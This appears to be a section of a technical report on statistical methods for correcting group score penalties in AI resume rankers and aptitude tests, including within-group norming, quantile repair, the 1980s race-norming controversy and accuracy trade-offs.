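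### Bias that was already in the inputs

In *Hiring Discrimination*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) proposed a flat correction before language models were in use. He imagined a hiring system that received a form with each candidate's name, age, race and gender, along with scores for skills such as written communication. An employer could submit forms with identical scores under different names to measure how much the system favoured each group, then adjust the hiring thresholds to give disadvantaged groups a bonus that roughly offset the bias. Kaufman suggested that someone could calculate these bonuses once for each industry and publish them.

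He withdrew the proposal after a reader named David pointed out that the skill scores could be biased too, for example if interviewers marked people down for an unfamiliar way of speaking. The test holds those scores constant, so it measures only the bias in the final decision. The bonus won't correct both biases unless there is good reason to think they are similar in size.

Suppose interviewers take 5 points from members of B and the decision system takes another 2. The audit finds only the system's 2 points, and a 2-point bonus leaves B's applicants with scores 5 points too low. If the interviewers had been fair, the audit would have found the same 2 points, and the same bonus would have been correct. This can also happen with resumes, for instance when a past manager's bias denied someone a promotion that the ranker now rewards.

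The objection shows that the bonus cannot correct for all the prejudice an applicant has faced, but an employer can still use the bonus just to remove the ranker's own penalty. Kaufman's industry-wide figures would work poorly for this today, since two employers in the same industry may use models with opposite biases. He also concluded that statistics on the skill scores alone cannot separate prejudice in those scores from real differences in ability, and that the only way forward is to get better at predicting job performance.

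## Rescoring applicants against their own group

Unlike a flat correction, a per-group score adjustment needs no audit. The original scores and a group label for each applicant are enough.

### The basic formulas

Let $\bar S_g$ be the average score in group $g$ and $s_g$ the standard deviation. Mean matching leaves A's scores alone and gives every member of B

$$S_i'=S_i+(\bar S_A-\bar S_B)$$

This is a borderline case because everyone in B gets the same number of points, as with a flat correction, but that number is calculated from the applicant pool and changes whenever the pool changes.

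Standardising within group also takes the spread into account. Everyone's score becomes

$$Z_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S_g}{s_g}$$

where $g$ is the applicant's own group. A $Z$ of 1 means one standard deviation above that group's average. An employer who wants ordinary-looking scores can convert back to A's scale with $\bar S_A+s_A Z_i$.

Within-group norming uses the percentile:

$$P_i=100\,F_g(S_i)$$

Here $F_g(s)$ is the share of group $g$ that scored $s$ or lower. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, norming and standardising rank everyone identically. With other distributions the rankings can differ, because standardising equalises only the averages and spreads, while norming equalises the whole distribution.

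A constant penalty cancels out in all these formulas. If the system takes $\delta$ points from everyone in B, B's average also falls by $\delta$, so nobody's distance from the average changes. If a vendor's update later removes the penalty, the adjusted scores stay correct as long as the employer recalculates the averages, whereas a flat correction would keep adding points for a penalty that no longer exists. Norming also removes a proportional penalty, since multiplying all of B's scores by 0.97 doesn't change their order. But no per-group rule can repair the order within B. If the system takes 4 points only from the applicants in B whose names it recognises, they still rank behind equally qualified members of their own group.

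These rules can also leave a penalty untouched or make it worse, because they respond to the score gap. When better qualifications in B exactly offset the penalty, the gap is zero and mean matching adds nothing to B's scores. If B's applicants are 5 points better qualified on average and lose 2 to the penalty, B's average is 3 points higher than A's. Mean matching then subtracts another 3 points from every score in B, leaving an applicant from B 5 points behind an equally qualified applicant from A.

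### Why equal averages do not give equal selection rates

When both groups in the running example had a spread of 10 points, mean matching, standardising and norming all produced the same shortlist. Now suppose B's spread is 8 points, while the averages remain 70 and 66 and the penalty remains 2 points. The cutoff of 82.8 passes 10% of A, and a cutoff of 70 passes 50%.

| Treatment of B's scores | Original score B needs to reach 82.8 | B passing at 82.8 | B passing at 70 |
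|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 1.8% | 31% |
| Flat correction of 2 points | 80.8 | 3.2% | 40% |
| Mean matching (4 points) | 78.8 | 5.5% | 50% |
| Standardising or norming | 76.2 | 10% | 50% |

The flat correction gives B the selection rates it would have had without the penalty. The per-group rules raise B's rates further, and at the higher cutoff they produce different results from one another.

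After mean matching, the cutoff of 82.8 is 12.8 points above both averages. That is 1.28 standard deviations for A but 1.6 for B, so fewer people in B reach it. In general, if the cutoff is $k$ points above the shared average, the selection rates are

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{s_A}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{s_B}\right)$$

They are equal when $k$ is zero, which is why mean matching works at a cutoff of 70. As the cutoff rises, B's impact ratio falls, from 0.55 when 10% of A passes to 0.18 when 1% does. Cutoffs below the average favor B. At a cutoff of 60, 84% of A and 89% of B pass.

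No fixed number of points can equalise the rates at every cutoff. Equalising them takes 4 points at a cutoff of 70 and about 6.6 at 82.8, which is more than the score gap. *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing* (Sackett and Wilk, 1994) compares several ways of adjusting employment test scores. According to Portland State University lecture notes on the article, bonus points can leave adverse impact when the lower-scoring group also has the smaller spread. If B had the larger spread, the bonus could raise B's pass rate above A's. With a spread of 12 points for B, mean matching would pass 14.3% of B at the 82.8 cutoff, and A's impact ratio would be 0.70.

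Standardising avoids this by stretching B's scores as well as shifting them. On A's scale, an applicant from B with a score of $S$ gains $4+0.25\,(S-66)$ points. The gain is zero at a score of 50, and applicants from B who score below that lose points, although this hardly matters for a shortlist.

Two groups' scores can differ in spread even when their qualifications do not. Suppose the qualification signals have a standard deviation of 8 points in both groups, but the ranker scores A's resumes less consistently, adding noise with a standard deviation of 6. A's scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2+6^2}=10$, and more people from A reach the top of the list, some of them by luck. Emelianov et al. (2021) show that an employer who picks the highest noisy estimates will under-represent the group with less noise. An employer who knows how noisy each group's scores are, and picks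 the people with the highest expected quality, will instead under-represent the group with more noise.

### Full and partial quantile repair

Quantile repair equalises the distributions, as norming does, but returns scores instead of percentiles. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, first build a target distribution. At each percentile $u$, they take the score that each group has there and use the median of those scores:

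$$F_T^{-1}(u)=\operatorname{median}_g\,F_g^{-1}(u)$$

Each applicant then receives the target score for their own percentile:

$$S_i'=F_T^{-1}\big(F_g(S_i)\big)$$

With two groups, the target is a score distribution halfway between theirs. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented SAT scores, which average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. The repaired scores average 475, with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625.

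In the running example with unequal spreads, the repaired scores have a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 9. Applicants rank in the same order as under norming, but group A's scores have fallen. If the employer leaves the cutoff at 82.8, only 5% of each group passes. To keep selecting 10%, the employer would have to lower the cutoff to about 79.5.

After a full repair, nobody can tell an applicant's group from the score, so any rule that uses only that score selects the groups at equal rates. Feldman and colleagues designed the method for the inputs to a decision system. They repaired each numerical input separately, so the groups can still differ in how those inputs combine. If experience and education are positively correlated in one group but not in the other, their sum will be more spread out in the first group even after both have been repaired. An employer who repairs the final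 score avoids this problem.

A full repair can destroy useful information. Feldman and colleagues measured the loss with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy fell from about 74% to 72% in US income data repaired by gender, and from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, in German credit data repaired by age.

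They therefore also propose a partial repair, which moves each score only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its target:

$$S_i'=(1-\lambda)\,S_i+\lambda\,F_T^{-1}\big(F_g(S_i)\big)$$

If both groups have a spread of 10 points, a half repair lowers A's average to 69 and raises B's to 67, which produces the same ranking as a flat correction of 2 points. If B's spread is 8 points, the half repair also halves the difference in spread. When 10% of A passes, 4.8% of B does, compared with 3.2% under the flat correction. An impact ratio of 0.8 would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.83.

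This version, which Feldman and colleagues call geometric, keeps applicants in order within their group. Their combinatorial version uses only scores that already occur in the data. It sorts the groups' scores at the applicant's percentile and moves the applicant part of the way along that list toward the median. This can make two members of the same group swap places, but both versions gave similar results in the tests.

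### Separate lists and score bands

Employers can get the effect of norming without calculating a new score. One of the methods Sackett and Wilk describe is to rank each group on its own list and select from the top of each in a set proportion. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for 150 places. If the employer takes two people from A for every one from B, the shortlist contains the top 100 from A and the top 50 from B. Norming would select the same people, the top 10% of each group. Taking equal numbers from the two lists would instead select 7.5% of A and 15% of B.

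Banding needs no group labels. The employer treats all scores within a range as equal and chooses among those applicants by another criterion, such as experience. If a resume scores 84 under an A name and 82 under a B name, the penalty makes no difference in a band from 80 to 85. But a resume that falls from 81 to 79 drops into the band below. With bands 5 points wide, a 2-point penalty moves about 40% of B's resumes down a band. The same share would lose five points if the system rounded scores to the nearest five.

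Banding does not always increase selection from the lower-scoring group. The second criterion may also favour the higher-scoring group, and a high band may contain few members of the lower-scoring one.

### The US Employment Service's normed aptitude test

In the 1980s the US Employment Service used within-group norming on its General Aptitude Test Battery, which state job offices used to refer applicants to employers. The Service combined each person's cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. By 1980 it had concluded that the test was useful for nearly all jobs, but Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below White applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. According to Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a 1994 critique of the practice, the Service feared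 that this gap would deter employers from using the test.

It therefore drew up separate conversion tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. In the job family that covered many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. In another family, 283 points for a Black applicant and 327 for a White applicant both became 70, so the two had the same priority for referral.

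Employers received the percentiles without the conversion tables or the applicants' groups. The National Academies committee that reviewed the system in 1989 warned that an employer could easily assume two applicants at the 70th percentile had done equally well on the test. The job offices also did not tell applicants that the tables differed by group, which the committee called deceptive.

It proposed reporting both an applicant's percentile within their own group, with the group named, and their chance of being a better-than-average worker, calculated from the same scale for everyone. If the test predicted performance as well as it did on average, people at the 50th percentile of their own group would have a 40% chance if they were Black, 44% if they were Hispanic and 50% otherwise. Employers could then see how far norming had moved a score and how little a large difference in test scores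 predicted about job performance.

The Justice Department regarded the practice as reverse discrimination and threatened to sue. Under a 1986 agreement, the Service stopped expanding the system until the committee reported. The committee recommended that score adjustments continue, but Congress banned them in 1991.

The committee justified the adjustments by pointing to capable workers whom the test wrongly rejected. According to Gottfredson, critics replied that when employers select from the top down, the adjustment mostly helps the higher-scoring members of a group, not the low scorers the test had rejected. In the running example, with a spread of 8 points in B, mean matching likewise changes the result only for people who originally scored between 78.8 and 82.8, which is 3.7% of the group. A flat correction also helps only people just below the cutoff.

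### Corrections based on scores and corrections based on labels

Doctors and psychologists still make similar adjustments when they screen people for cognitive impairment. *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores* (González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni, June 2026) sorts these corrections by the information they use. A Type I correction, such as a standardised score or percentile, uses the person's score and the distribution of scores in their demographic group. A Type II correction uses only the score and the group label. For example, some clinicians add 1 point to a person's MoCA test score if the person has had 12 years of education or less. Type III covers all other corrections.

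Under this scheme, a flat correction is Type II, while standardising and norming are Type I. Mean matching is also Type I if the employer treats A's average as fixed, because the points added to B's scores then depend only on B's average.

González-Pérez and colleagues prove that a Type I correction cannot introduce a group difference where there was none. If the raw scores of people with the same true condition, impaired or unimpaired, have the same distribution in every group, then so do the corrected scores, because identical distributions produce identical corrections. Type II corrections lack this guarantee. If education made no difference to MoCA scores, the extra point would still go to people with less education and put them ahead. A flat correction for a penalty that no longer exists likewise puts the people who receive it ahead.

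This safeguard requires norms drawn only from people known to be unimpaired. An employer would need norms from applicants known to be capable of the job, but nobody knows which applicants in a pool are capable. Norms from the whole pool mix capable applicants with the rest, so the proof no longer applies.

Suppose a ranker gives capable applicants an average score of 80 and the others 60, regardless of group. Half of A's applicants are capable, compared with 30% of B's, so A averages 70 and B averages 66. Mean matching adds 4 points to every score in B, so its capable applicants now average 84, while A's still average 80. If the employer could calculate the norms from capable applicants alone, both averages would be 80 and the correction would be zero.

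González-Pérez and colleagues also give conditions under which correcting the scores makes screening less accurate, even with norms from people known to be unimpaired.

### Small groups

An average or a percentile from a small group depends heavily on who happened to apply. With 25 applicants in each group and a standard deviation of 10 points within each, the measured score gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Even if the groups' long-run averages were equal, mean matching would typically move B's scores up or down by about 2 points. The audit of 100 resumes in the running example measured the penalty with a standard error of 0.3 points. Measuring the score gap that precisely would take about 2,200 applicants from each group.

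Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, study the same problem for percentiles. In their example, a university department hires across fields with different publishing habits, so it compares each candidate with others in the same field. The best candidate in one field this year might be mediocre in a typical year. The authors therefore focus on the candidate's true percentile among everyone who might have applied, which the department can only estimate. For someone whose true percentile is 90, the estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentile points in a group of 20 and about 1.3 in a group of 500.

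Kearns and colleagues study how to ensure, for almost any set of applicants, that nobody has a better chance of selection than someone with a higher true percentile. They prove that only drawing lots among all the applicants can guarantee this exactly. Their practical alternative adds random noise before selection, so that people with similar percentiles have similar chances. The size of the smallest group limits how well this alternative performs.

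Even the definition of a percentile matters in a small group. Suppose B has five applicants and the best scores 76. Under the formula given earlier, this person is at the 100th percentile and ties with the best applicant from A, although about 27% of A scored above 76. Another common definition counts the applicant being ranked as one half instead of one, which puts this person at the 90th percentile. That corresponds to a score of 82.8 in A, right at the cutoff.

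A small group also makes quantile repair less precise for everyone else. Feldman and colleagues divided every group into as many slices as the smallest group had members. With 40 applicants from B and 1,000 from A, each slice contains 25 people from A, and all 25 receive the same repaired score. An employer who wanted only the top 1% of A could not tell from the repaired scores which 10 of the top 25 to choose.

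### Scores that depend on who else applied

Suppose B's five applicants score 58, 62, 66, 68 and 76, an average of 66, and A's average is 70. Mean matching raises the best of the five from 76 to 80. If another person from B applies and scores 84, B's average rises to 69 and the resume that scored 76 gets only 77. If the new applicant scores 36, the average falls to 61 and that resume gets 85, enough to pass the cutoff of 82.8. Someone could exploit this by sending deliberately bad applications under B names.

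If applications arrive over several weeks, the same resume could pass on Monday and fail on Friday. The employer can avoid this by scoring everyone after the deadline, or by calculating the norms once from earlier applicants and keeping them fixed, though those norms may not fit the current pool.

The Employment Service had this problem because its norms came from people already working in various jobs. If an employer required a qualification related to the test score, the applicants would be more alike than the norm group, and the gap between groups would probably be smaller. The national norms would then overcorrect. For instance, if the tables added 4 points but the gap among the applicants was 3, B's average would end up 1 point above A's. With a spread of 9 points in both groups, about 12% of B would pass when 10% of A did.

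The National Academies committee found signs of such mismatches when it applied the norms to workers in 72 jobs. The median gap between minority and other workers was 0.85 standard deviations, but the gap was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. Chance alone would have produced a narrower range. With a cutoff that accepted half of the other workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%.

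The spread of scores varies too. *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms* (1994) compared the scores of applicants for 80 jobs on the Wonderlic test with those of a large sample of applicants for many jobs. It reports that, except in the simplest jobs, the standard deviation among applicants for one job was on average 10% smaller than in the large sample.

Pooling jobs can also inflate the gap. The committee gave an example with two jobs and six applicants from each group. In the first job, minority applicants averaged 14 points and majority applicants 20. In the second, the averages were 17 and 23. The gap was 6 points in each job but 7 when the jobs were pooled. This happened because four of the six minority applicants had applied for the lower-scoring job, while four of the six majority applicants had applied for the higher-scoring one. The committee recommended calculating the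 gap within each job and then averaging over jobs. It thought a separate adjustment for every job in every locality was impractical and suggested norms for clusters of similar jobs.

### Applicants in more than one group

Matching average scores by race and then by gender can leave the averages unequal across combinations of race and gender. This can happen, for example, when the four combinations have equal numbers of applicants and only women in racial group B start with a lower average.

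| | Original average | After adding both gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men in A | 70 | 70 |
| Women in A | 70 | 74 |
| Men in B | 70 | 74 |
| Women in B | 62 | 70 |

The gap between A and B is 4 points, and so is the gap between men and women. Adding 4 points for belonging to B and 4 for being a woman brings the average for each race and each gender to 72. But women in A and men in B, who started with no disadvantage, are now 4 points ahead of men in A and women in B.

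The employer can instead treat each combination of demographic traits as its own group, but the groups shrink quickly. With 200 applicants, four racial groups and two genders leave an average of 25 people per combination, and adding three age bands leaves about 8. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 8 scores has a standard error of 3.5 points, nearly as large as the 4-point gap the employer wants to remove.

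When Feldman and colleagues repaired the income data by race and gender jointly, accuracy fell only slightly more than when they repaired it by just one of the two, whichever lowered accuracy more. They attribute this partly to the dataset's size of 48,842 records, which kept every subgroup large enough.

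## Accuracy when part of the score gap reflects qualifications

Mean matching and norming remove the whole score gap, including any part that comes from real differences in qualifications. Whether this makes the shortlist more or less accurate depends on how large that part is.

### Two worlds with the same scores

In the running example, group A averages 70 points and group B averages 66, both with a spread of 10. Two situations could produce these scores. In the *penalty world*, the groups are equally qualified, and the system subtracts 4 points from the score of every applicant in B. In the *qualifications world*, there is no penalty, and B's applicants are on average 4 points less qualified. The score distributions are identical in both worlds, so an employer cannot determine from the scores alone which world they are in.

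Suppose an applicant deserves a place if their qualifications alone would earn more than 82.8 points, and ignore noise for now. The table shows the number of mistakes among 1,000 applicants from B.

| Correction to B's scores | B applicants who pass | Mistakes in the penalty world | Mistakes in the qualifications world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 54 wrongly rejected | None |
| Flat correction of 2 points | 69 | 31 wrongly rejected | 23 wrongly admitted |
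| Mean matching or norming | 100 | None | 54 wrongly admitted |

An accurate paired-resume audit would find a 4-point penalty in the penalty world and none in the qualifications world, so a flat correction equal to the penalty it found would make no mistakes in either. In the running example, where the penalty is 2 points, leaving the scores alone would wrongly reject 23 people from B, and mean matching would wrongly admit 31.

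If the number of places is fixed, mistakes about group B also affect group A. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 146 places, mean matching gives each group 73 places, while the raw ranking gives 100 to A and 46 to B. About 27 places go to the wrong people if the raw ranking is used when the score gap comes from a penalty against B, or if mean matching is used when the gap reflects qualifications.

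Algorithmic fairness researchers have named the assumptions behind these worlds. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that fairness claims need such an assumption because nobody can observe people's true qualities directly. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the data closely reflect those qualities, as in the qualifications world. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, as in the penalty world. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) formalizes this second assumption. The running example fits neither, since half of its score gap comes from the penalty.

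### What job performance can reveal

Records of how people perform after being hired can help. If a system is biased against B, the members of B who only just pass should turn out better than the members of A who only just pass. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives how large the difference should be. In this report's notation, applicants from B at the cutoff exceed those from A in true quality by

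$$\lambda\,\delta+(1-\lambda)(\mu_B-\mu_A)$$

Here $\mu_B-\mu_A$ is the difference in the groups' average true quality, and $\lambda$ is the score's reliability, the share of its variation within a group that reflects true quality instead of noise. The second term arises because a high score is partly luck, and a member of a lower-scoring group probably needed more luck to reach the cutoff.

With a reliability of 0.5, applicants from B at the cutoff are 2 points better than those from A in the penalty world and 2 points worse in the qualifications world, so the test distinguishes the two worlds. But in the running example, the 2-point penalty and the 2-point difference in qualifications cancel exactly, so the employer would see equal performance at the cutoff and might conclude that there was no penalty.

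*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proves that no test using only outcomes, groups and scores can distinguish between two scenarios in which these have the same joint distribution. In one scenario, the best score depends directly on a person's group or a stand-in for it. In the other, it depends only on a feature that itself predicts the outcome. A paired-resume audit can provide the missing information.

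### The 1989 comparison of referral rules

Even a score with no penalty is an imperfect predictor of job performance. This was the main concern of the National Academies committee that reviewed the US Employment Service's normed aptitude test. The committee compared several rules for deciding which applicants to refer to employers, using two sets of assumptions.

Under the simpler assumptions, test scores had a correlation of .20 with job performance in both groups, and a given score predicted the same performance in either group. The minority group made up 30% of applicants and scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average. The alternative assumptions came from 72 studies of people who already had jobs. The correlation was only .15 for minority workers. Their scores also varied less, and they performed somewhat worse than majority workers with the same score.

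The table shows the results when 20% of the majority group is referred. The performance-based rule adds slightly less than the full gap to minority scores.

| Referral rule | Minority referred, simpler assumptions | Correlation with performance | Minority referred, alternative assumptions | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ranking | 4% | .22 | 3% | .23 |
| Within-group norming | 20% | .20 | 18% | .18 |
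| Performance-based | 19% | .20 | 16% | .19 |

Raw scores correlate most strongly with performance because the group difference in scores is slightly informative. Under the simpler assumptions, the minority group's average performance is 0.18 standard deviations lower, and norming discards that information. The committee also considered referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score, but this cut the correlation to .13 or less without increasing minority referrals much.

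The expected performance of the people selected is roughly the correlation multiplied by their average standardised score. If an employer takes the top 10% of all applicants, norming lowers expected performance from about 0.39 to 0.35 standard deviations above average under the simpler assumptions, and from about 0.40 to 0.32 under the alternative ones. The committee considered the loss trivial when one applicant in three is selected, but noted that it grows when there are 10 or 20 good candidates for each job. Many employers who use resume rankers have that many good candidates for each job.

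### Deriving the performance-based adjustment

The performance-based rule aims to give equally good workers the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Suppose test scores and performance are measured in standard deviations, their correlation within each group is $r$, and the gap in average test scores is $m$. If the same line predicts performance from test scores in both groups, its slope is $r$, so the gap in average performance is $rm$.

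Now compare workers from the two groups who perform equally well. The line that predicts test scores from performance also has a slope of $r$, so the performance gap accounts for only $r\times rm$ of the test gap. The remainder is the gap between equally good workers:

$$m-r^2m=(1-r^2)\,m$$

Adding this amount to every minority score closes that gap. With a correlation of .2, the adjustment removes 96% of the original gap, which is why the performance-based rule and norming gave such similar results. With a correlation of .3, the committee's average estimate for the test, it removes 91%. A test that predicted performance perfectly would need no adjustment.

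The effect on individuals is large when the correlation is low. Under the committee's simpler assumptions, a majority worker who performs at the majority average has about a 20% chance of referral under raw ranking. A minority worker who performs equally well has about a 4% chance, even though the test contains no penalty and predicts equally well for both groups.

The formula changes when the score penalizes one group. Suppose $\delta$ points of the gap come from the penalty and $q$ points reflect qualifications. If the same line would predict performance in both groups without the penalty, the score gap between equally good workers is $\delta+(1-r^2)q$. In the running example, this is 3.82 points when the correlation is .3 and 2.38 points when it is .9. The performance-based adjustment is therefore close to mean matching when the predictor is weak, and shrinks toward the audited penalty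 as prediction improves.

*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) proposes a similar correction for university admissions, choosing each group's adjustment so that qualified applicants in every group are equally likely to be rejected. Both rules require a measure of qualification that does not come from the score.

### The carpenter data

The committee used test scores and supervisor ratings for 136 working carpenters to illustrate the conflict between two ideas of fairness. It divided both the scores and the ratings into high and low at arbitrary cutoffs. The last column of the table comes from Gottfredson, who later estimated the effect of giving Black carpenters enough extra points for good workers of both races to pass at nearly equal rates.

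| Supervisor's rating and test result | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters with adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good worker, passed | 60 | 8 | 14 |
| Good worker, failed | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor worker, passed | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor worker, failed | 11 | 24 | 12 |

An employer who wants to know how well a pass predicts good work would compare the people who passed. With unadjusted scores, 87% of the White carpenters who passed were good workers, compared with 62% of the Black carpenters who passed. Among those who failed, 50% of the White carpenters and 25% of the Black carpenters were good workers. By this standard, Black carpenters' scores were too high.

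Judged by good carpenters' chances of passing, the test was unfair to Black carpenters, because 85% of good White carpenters passed but only 50% of good Black carpenters did. The 50% is very imprecise because the data include only 16 good Black carpenters, but the conflict between fairness standards does not depend on the small sample. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) notes that an imperfect predictor cannot give a score the same meaning in every group and also have equal error rates, unless the groups have the same share of good outcomes.

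### The dispute over adjusting the scores

The committee preferred to equalise the chances of good workers. It argued that raw ranking excluded many capable minority workers for a small gain in performance, and that the test's errors should not fall most heavily on groups that already face discrimination. It did not claim that race caused the errors, since low scorers of any race are more likely to be wrongly rejected and high scorers to be wrongly accepted.

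Gottfredson objected that the committee had counted only some of the errors. In her calculation, the adjustment reduces the number of good Black carpenters who fail from 8 to 2, but raises the number of poor ones who pass from 5 to 17. The test then classifies 58% of Black carpenters correctly, down from 71%. If an employer hired everyone who passed, 55% of the Black carpenters hired would be poor workers, compared with 13% of the White ones.

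She also pointed out that the committee's standard cannot be fully met. After the adjustment, good workers have nearly equal chances of passing, but 59% of poorly performing Black carpenters pass, compared with 45% of poorly performing White ones. Dividing people into good and poor performers also hides differences within each category, and moving the dividing line can change how unfair the test appears.

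In Gottfredson's figures, the adjustment admits six more good Black carpenters but also 12 more poor ones. If these two kinds of error are the only concern, the adjustment is worthwhile to someone who thinks rejecting a good worker is more than twice as bad as accepting a poor one. Gottfredson argued that the committee had presented such a value judgment as a scientific conclusion and should have stated its values openly. The objection is strong, but ranking by raw scores also requires a judgment about which errors matter.

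Critics also disputed the size of the adjustment. According to Gottfredson, the committee underestimated how well the test predicted performance, partly because it did not correct for the narrow range of scores in its data. If the true correlation were .5 instead of .3, the performance-based rule would add 75% of the gap instead of 91%.

To avoid taking referrals away from majority applicants, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the normed ranking. In the running example with 146 places, this would refer 100 people from A and 73 from B, which is 27 more people than places. The employer would still have to choose among them.

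### When the measure of performance is biased

All these comparisons treat the supervisors' ratings as correct, but the committee acknowledged that they might be biased. Suppose supervisors had wrongly rated ten good Black carpenters as poor, two who passed the test and eight who failed. Correcting the ratings would raise the share of good workers from 62% to 77% among Black carpenters who passed and from 25% to 50% among those who failed, the same as for White carpenters. Most of the apparent advantage to Black carpenters would disappear. The share of good Black carpenters who passed would fall from 50% to 38%, which would strengthen the committee's case.

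Rankers that learn from past human decisions face the same problem. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as the true measure of quality. The researchers raised men's scores and lowered women's by a varying amount, then trained models on the altered scores. As the artificial bias grew, the share of women among the top 20% fell to almost zero, and the quality of the selected class, measured by the original scores, also fell. Checking such a model against the altered scores would have hidden the damage, since those scores contained the same bias.

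A fairness rule can sometimes repair this kind of error. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that wrongly label many good members of one group as bad, or leave them out. It proves that requiring equal selection rates across groups among people labelled good can produce the classifier that is most accurate on the true data, provided the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large enough. Requiring equal selection rates across whole groups, as norming does, works under a narrower range of conditions.

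Isley and colleagues also found a case in which removing an apparent penalty did harm. Before they added any bias, a model based on text embeddings scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version, on a scale from 4 to 20. The difference nearly disappeared in models with better information about academic records, so the admissions officers were probably not biased against men. The model had apparently been using gender as a proxy for qualifications that the embeddings captured poorly. When the researchers averaged the two versions' scores, women lost places that their true scores justified.

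A paired-resume audit cannot show whether a penalty makes the score a better or worse predictor, so a flat correction that removes the penalty exactly may still make selection less accurate. Even if the penalty improves accuracy, it is unfair to qualified applicants who lose points because of it.

### When corrected scores are more accurate

González-Pérez and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem in screening for cognitive impairment, where a low score leads to further examination. They consider corrections that give unimpaired people the same distribution of scores in every demographic group, and assume that, within each group, a lower score never makes impairment less likely. They then compare how many impaired people the raw and corrected scores identify when the cutoffs wrongly flag the same share of unimpaired people.

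Theorem 1 gives a condition under which raw scores do at least as well as corrected ones. The groups whose unimpaired members tend to score low must also be the groups in which a person with a raw score at the cutoff is more likely to be impaired. For example, healthy older people score lower on memory tests, but dementia is also more common at older ages, so an age correction can discard useful information about risk.

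Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. Corrected scores do at least as well if the groups whose unimpaired members score low are less likely to be impaired at a given corrected score. These groups' low scores are then misleading, so correcting them helps.

The researchers tested the first condition on 1,317 people who had taken the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and reasoning. They found significant evidence in favour of raw scores at two of five cutoffs, and the results at the other three were unclear. Under a model with stronger assumptions, the results favoured raw scores at every cutoff. The researchers detected sensitivity to age in the raw scores but not in the corrected ones, so the more accurate score was less even-handed, as in the committee's comparison.

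### Applying the theorems to hiring

In hiring, being unable to do the job corresponds to impairment, and a low score leads to rejection. Suppose that incapable applicants score 20 points lower on average than capable ones, that scores among both capable and incapable applicants have a standard deviation of 10, and that a penalty lowers every B applicant's score by 2 points. Suppose also that half of A's applicants are capable. A flat correction of 2 points gives capable applicants from both groups the same distribution of scores, so the theorems apply to this correction.

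The normal model that González-Pérez and colleagues use to illustrate their theorems then gives these results:

| Share of B's applicants who are capable | More accurate score |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Corrected |
| Between 40% and 50% | The theorems do not settle it |
| 40% or less | Raw |

If exactly 40% of B's applicants are capable, the penalty happens to match what group membership indicates about the chance of being unsuitable. No rule based on the score and the group could then be more accurate than the raw score. But the penalty lowers the scores of capable members of B because others in their group are less often capable. An employer who objects to judging individuals this way has a reason to remove the penalty even when doing so reduces accuracy somewhat.

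Whether the theorems favour the flat correction or norming depends on how often people in each group can do the job, which employers rarely know. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, so they have no performance records for the applicants just below the cutoff, who matter most for the choice of correction.

Some researchers avoid performance records. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of resumes in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. They did this because human ratings and past hiring decisions may be wrong or biased. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs on average, and larger and newer models generally did better than smaller and older ones.

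This kind of test can show that a ranker gives higher scores to applicants with the qualifications in a job advert, but not how well those qualifications predict performance or how many of each group's applicants are capable. To estimate either, an employer would have to track how well the people it hires perform, ideally including some who scored below the usual cutoff.

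## Choosing a correction when the penalty is uncertain

An employer has only an audit's estimate of the group penalty. If the estimate is poor, correcting by it can make the scores less accurate than they were before.

### When a correction does more harm than good

Let $\delta$ be the true penalty and $\hat\delta$ an unbiased estimate with standard error $s$. If the employer does nothing, every member of B scores $\delta$ points too low, and the squared error is $\delta^2$. If the employer adds $\hat\delta$ points, the remaining error is $\hat\delta-\delta$, and its expected square is the variance of the estimate, $s^2$. The correction therefore helps on this measure only when

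$$s<|\delta|$$

For example, if the true penalty is 0.5 points and the standard error is 1.5, leaving the scores alone gives a squared error of 0.25, while correcting them gives a squared error of 2.25 on average. In the running example, where the penalty is 2 points and the audit's standard error is 0.3, the figures are 4 and 0.09, so the correction is clearly worthwhile.

Squared error is a sensible measure when the number of places is fixed. A correction that is off by 2 points puts about twice as many wrong people on the shortlist as one that is off by 1 point. The average difference in qualifications between them and the people they displace also doubles, so the total loss is about four times as large.

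An audit can pass this test long before its result is statistically significant. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, 36 pairs give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is the break-even point for a half-point penalty. Detecting that penalty reliably takes about 283 pairs.

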